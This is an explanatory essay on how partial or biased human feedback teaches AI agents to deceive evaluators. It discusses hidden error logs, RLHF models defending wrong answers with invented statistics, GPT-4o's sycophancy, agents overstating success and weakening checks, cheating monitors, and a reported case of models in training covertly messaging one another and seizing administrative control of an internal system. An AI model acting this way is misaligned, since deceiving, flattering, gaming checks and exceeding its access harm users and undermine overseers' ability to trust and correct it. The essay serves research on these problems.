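*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when evaluators see only part of what an agent does. In one example, an agent installs software for a user who sees only the log, and the agent can hide error messages during the installation. Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −4 to the user, a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because it is harder to fix, and no attempt is worth 0. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. A user who thinks these equally likely values the empty log at −3, so prefers it to an honest error message. Training on this user's answers teaches the agent to hide its failures. To remove the incentive, the user would have to believe that an empty log has more than a two-thirds chance of meaning a hidden failure.

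Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging. If the user takes the missing entry to mean that the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce long logs that the user doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

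They prove that one of these two problems must occur whenever the best-looking policy is not actually the best. As with any faulty reward, training can prefer a worse policy $\hat\pi$ to the best one, $\pi^*$, only if the errors favour $\hat\pi$. Here the errors are the user's own. If $E^+$ is the average amount by which the user overestimates a policy's behaviour and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

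$$\big[E^+(\hat\pi) - E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[E^-(\pi^*) - E^-(\hat\pi)\big] > 0$$

At least one bracket must be positive. If the left one is, the agent makes the user overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. If the right one is, the agent gives up some real performance to avoid being underestimated, which they call *overjustification*. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the user, but not that the agent intends to mislead anyone.

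A learning algorithm could try to allow for the user's blind spots. Even if it knew exactly what the user would believe after every observation and had unlimited comparisons, it might not be able to learn everything the user wants. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the user's answers can't reveal how much they would mind that setting. In four small simulations, allowing for the blind spots produced the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those results to luck. Ordinary training didn't produce the best policy in any of the four. Doing this for a real user would be much harder, because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms beliefs about the entire state of a computer.

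### Answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models on two tasks, then asked people to check outputs from before and after training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check each answer and its supporting argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could write their own tests.

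Training barely increased the share of correct outputs, but people approved more of them:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

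The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, so they were not making less effort. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available. Models rewarded for full correctness misled people far less often.

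The reading results are weaker evidence than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them. The model answering the questions saw only a short extract, which lacked the necessary information for 86 to 88 per cent of them. When they repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, with no sign of reward hacking. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, it learned little.

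Wen told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentioned the restriction. They found that the set-up also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain a model on that task or repeat the human evaluation.

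The experiments therefore support Lang and colleagues' point that an evaluator without the relevant information can end up rewarding persuasion. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens when the evaluator can check the answer.

### Approval as a reward

An evaluator can also have all the information and still prefer the wrong answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

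Adding users' ratings to the reward can lead an agent to flatter. Suppose the main reward is 1 unit higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, while users' ratings are 2 units higher for the flattering answer. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer earns more in total when $2w > 1-w$, that is, when the ratings have more than a third of the weight. Ratings from more users would not change this threshold.

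The same preference also affected the checks before release. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. User trials are a poor way to catch sycophancy because they measure the approval that a sycophantic model has learned to seek. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over concerns like the testers', even when user trials look good.

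Users' reactions can be a better guide when users can tell from the work whether the agent succeeded. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team used a language model to classify engineers' reactions in 535,737 exchanges between professional software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding the engineers' opening requests, 76.6 per cent were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive. The team then trained a model to move away from behaviour that had drawn complaints and towards behaviour that had drawn praise. It solved 59.8 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 54.2 per cent for a model that only imitated the same conversations.

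Engineers can run the code and complain when it breaks, but someone who asks ChatGPT whether their business plan is brilliant has no such test. Even an engineer may miss a bug and move on to the next request as if the code worked. The Qwen team's method leaves neutral exchanges like this one out of its comparison between good and bad behaviour, but still trains the model to imitate them, so the model can learn faults that nobody spotted.

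Agents sometimes exploit this. Rogero reports that in August 2026 the research organisation Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for cases where agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both in one collection, where nearly 2 per cent of transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. A user who rates such a session from the agent's summary is in the same position as the user who reads the log with the errors removed.

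### Agents that help the user judge

Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which would extend reward modelling to work that users cannot judge alone, such as machine code or a change with delayed effects. The user first trains an agent, $A_1$, on a task they can judge. $A_1$ then helps the user evaluate a harder task, and the user trains $A_2$ with this assisted feedback. $A_2$ helps the user train $A_3$, and so on.

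Suppose a parent wants a robot that runs the whole household. They can't watch ten hours of video every evening, but they can tell from a five-second clip whether a robot came too close to a child. They train an agent, $A_1$, to find near misses in video. After the household robot, $A_2$, does a day's housework, $A_1$ shows the parent the worst moments, and the parent uses them to judge the robot's work. Leike and colleagues instead use the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel, with assistants that summarise the plot and check the spelling so that the user doesn't have to read every draft.

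This works only if helping to judge a task is easier than doing it. The user must also divide the evaluation without leaving out anything important. If $A_1$ looks only for near misses, $A_2$ can leave the oven on without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to check while another looks for omissions.

In the comments on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong, Leike described a version with two opposing agents. One proposes a plan $x$, and the other points out its most serious weakness $y$. The human only has to decide whether the plan survives that criticism, written $\varphi(x,y)$. The first agent succeeds if

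$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$$

that is, if it finds a plan that survives every criticism. The human never has to search for weaknesses, but does have to recognise a real one.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. A simple model shows why this matters. Let $e_k$ be the error in agent $A_k$, $\varepsilon$ the new error introduced at each step, and $r$ the share of the previous agent's error that carries over:

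$$e_k = \varepsilon + r\,e_{k-1}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, the error never exceeds 2 per cent when $r = 0.5$, but when $r = 1.5$ it reaches 13 per cent by the fifth agent and keeps growing. Leike and colleagues hope to keep errors from growing by using several agents at each step or training agents to look for mistakes, but nobody has measured $r$ for a long chain of agents.

### How well AI assistance has worked

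Experiments have mostly tested a single step of this process. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about work done at OpenAI, Leike (2024) described a model trained to criticise code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded them, which gave the critic examples with known faults. The trained critic missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. Leike estimated that achieving this improvement through initial training instead would have taken about 30 times as much computing.

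The more important test was whether the critic helped people tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. Evaluators did slightly better on average with the critic, but the difference could have been due to chance. A critic trained on inserted bugs also finds those more easily than the bugs that models make by themselves.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. They trained an "honest" model to solve school mathematics problems correctly in ways a small checking model would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that the checking model would also accept. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became more accurate at judging the solutions. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate. But the model trained to be easy to check solved fewer problems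 than it could have.

Leike also described tests in which a small model supervised a larger one. The larger model often did better than its supervisor on ordinary language tasks, but was hardly better at predicting which answer people prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that human feedback alone will not be enough once models know more than the people judging them, but noted that people differ from small models.

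More recently, the Qwen team tested a judge that works without a person. A language model scored web pages using a checklist for each of 671 tasks, with about 26 items on average. Its ranking of eight systems correlated closely with people's (0.81 to 0.91), but it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 per cent of individual contests between two pages. Training needs rewards for single pages, and such a judge can give unreliable ones even when it is good enough to compare systems.

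Training with judges that looked only at code and screenshots also led models to write longer and longer code. The team therefore built a judge that clicks through the page in a browser and scores what happens. Models trained with this judge got higher test scores without the extra length. Clicking through the page, like pointing a second camera at the robot hand, gave the judge information that the agent could not easily fake.

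To judge whole software projects, the team used an agent that inspects the code and writes its own tests. Early versions often read the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, or made excuses for failed tests. With clearer instructions, the judge picked the best of up to four attempts 67.4 per cent of the time, up from 57.9 per cent. Even more detailed instructions lowered the rate to 59.6 per cent.

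### Is judging still easier than doing?

The Qwen team concludes from its experience with coding agents that checking a complex solution is now harder than producing one, the reverse of the usual assumption. It describes a trade-off between three kinds of check. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but cover only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges cover more but are easier to exploit. Experts are reliable but too expensive to use on every attempt.

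Users report similar difficulties. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which 84 per cent of developers used AI coding tools, but nearly half did not trust the output. In another survey, less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains but also the most trouble reviewing the results. These developers may therefore be the least able to correct the agents they benefit from.

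The Qwen team's own experiments test automatic checks under heavy training, where a model makes many attempts and training reinforces any that wrongly pass. They do not compare how long a person takes to check a program with how long a person takes to write one. Judging a single program may still be easier than writing it, even if no fixed judge can remain reliable against that many attempts. The team's remedy is to keep improving the judge as the agent improves.

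The team tried this with a monitor that checked for cheating, such as searching the web for the published solution, and penalised it during training. An AI reviewer regularly examined new attempts and added any new tricks to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model passed by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share it passed without cheating rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. But these figures rely on the monitor to detect cheating. Any trick it missed would count as honest success, so the true rate could be higher.

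Other work tries to focus the available checking where it helps most. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that a coding agent solved 76.0 per cent of tasks when a model checked every step, at 2.32 times the normal cost. When the model checked only the final steps, which were 4 per cent of the total, the agent solved 76.6 per cent at 1.29 times the normal cost. Checking only at the end suits code that nobody has used yet, but it is too late if the agent has already deleted a user's files.

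A checker should also report which requirements it lacks the evidence to judge. *Veritas* (2026) describes AI-written checks that must begin by listing the evidence they will receive. If nothing on the list could show whether the agent met a requirement, the check must mark that requirement as unchecked. This prevents a false pass and shows the developer what is missing, but the agent still has no reason to meet a requirement that nobody checks.

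### Are users safe judges?

Wei Dai, a forum contributor, responded to the 2018 paper with a more basic objection that better assistance would not settle. People's judgement is known to be sound only in a narrow range of familiar situations. A very capable agent could change a user's surroundings so much that the user's judgement became unreliable, and then keep acting on that judgement. Dai compared the user to a program that gives sensible answers to some inputs and random answers to the rest. An agent that optimised for the random answers would count as aligned under a naive definition, but few people would accept the result.

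Leike agreed that the problem was important, and replied that people must at least notice when their judgement is unreliable and ask for help or use some fallback. But he considered it outside the scope of the paper, which dealt with aligning one agent with one user, which he saw as the hardest technical part. Dai answered that the two problems can't be neatly separated, since it is hard even to say what alignment with a user means without saying when that user is wrong. Dai would accept the narrower problem as a useful first step, as long as researchers make clear how much it leaves unsolved.

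Paul Christiano had developed a similar approach called *iterated amplification*. Amplification makes an agent more capable, for example by letting it split up tasks, and a second step trains a faster agent to match the result. Both steps are meant to preserve alignment, and Christiano expected at least one of them to contain almost all the difficulty. He also thought it reasonably likely that the process would start from a simple core of reasoning designed to accept correction, instead of from a human. The process would then depend less on a user's judgement, but someone would still have to design the core.

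The GPT-4o update supports part of Dai's objection. Users' approval became a bad guide when a chatbot learned to be agreeable, even though the chatbot was not superhuman. Leike's fallback also depends on people knowing when they cannot judge. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training the model made evaluators more likely to approve wrong answers with complete confidence, though flaws in the experiment make it uncertain how common this is. None of these studies put people in the radically altered surroundings that Dai had in mind.

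### Can feedback steer an agent that learns from experience?

The dispute resumed in 2025, when the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that agents would learn mainly from their own experience. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes quotes their proposal for steering such agents and argues against it.

Silver and Sutton suggest building rewards from things an agent can measure. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. In a simple version,

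$$r_w(s) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i(s)$$

where each $x_i$ is a measurement and $w_i$ is its weight. The agent maximises $r_w$, while the user's reports of satisfaction gradually adjust the weights. A little human feedback could thus guide a great deal of learning. Silver's example is an agent told to make paperclips. If it made so many that people became distressed, their distress would change the reward before the agent could cover the world with them. Silver did not claim to have a complete answer and said that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

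Byrnes objects that a powerful agent could exploit every one of these measurements. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. If expressions of satisfaction count, it could force those too. Adjusting the weights does not help if every combination leads to something terrible, and Byrnes calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Byrnes accepts that developers can keep correcting rewards for now, but sees danger when an agent can foresee the corrections and plans around them.

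How much harm a poor reward can cause depends on what the agent can do. An agent rewarded for a user's steps can't do much harm if it can only send reminders to go for a walk. For agents like that, Silver's account is plausible, and continuing feedback has often corrected bad rewards in games and simulated robots. But there is ample evidence that agents exploit measurements, so user feedback alone cannot make a poor measurement safe.

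The evidence on stronger agents is mixed and mostly indirect, because Byrnes's argument concerns agents that learn far less from human text than today's language models do. Rogero reports that when Anthropic used human feedback on a model that had learned to hack its rewards, related misbehaviour disappeared from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that as training progressed, o3 increasingly followed what it had been taught about the grader's preferences over human instructions when the two conflicted. Both results suggest that an agent can learn to satisfy the feedback it gets without adopting the aim behind it.

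A case from 2026 comes closer to the failure that Byrnes predicts. According to Rogero, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and then to gain administrative control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. OpenAI could not give feedback on behaviour it had not noticed, and its first correction did not last. But Rogero does not report that the models had planned for OpenAI's response, and the company could still cut off their access once it found out what they were doing.
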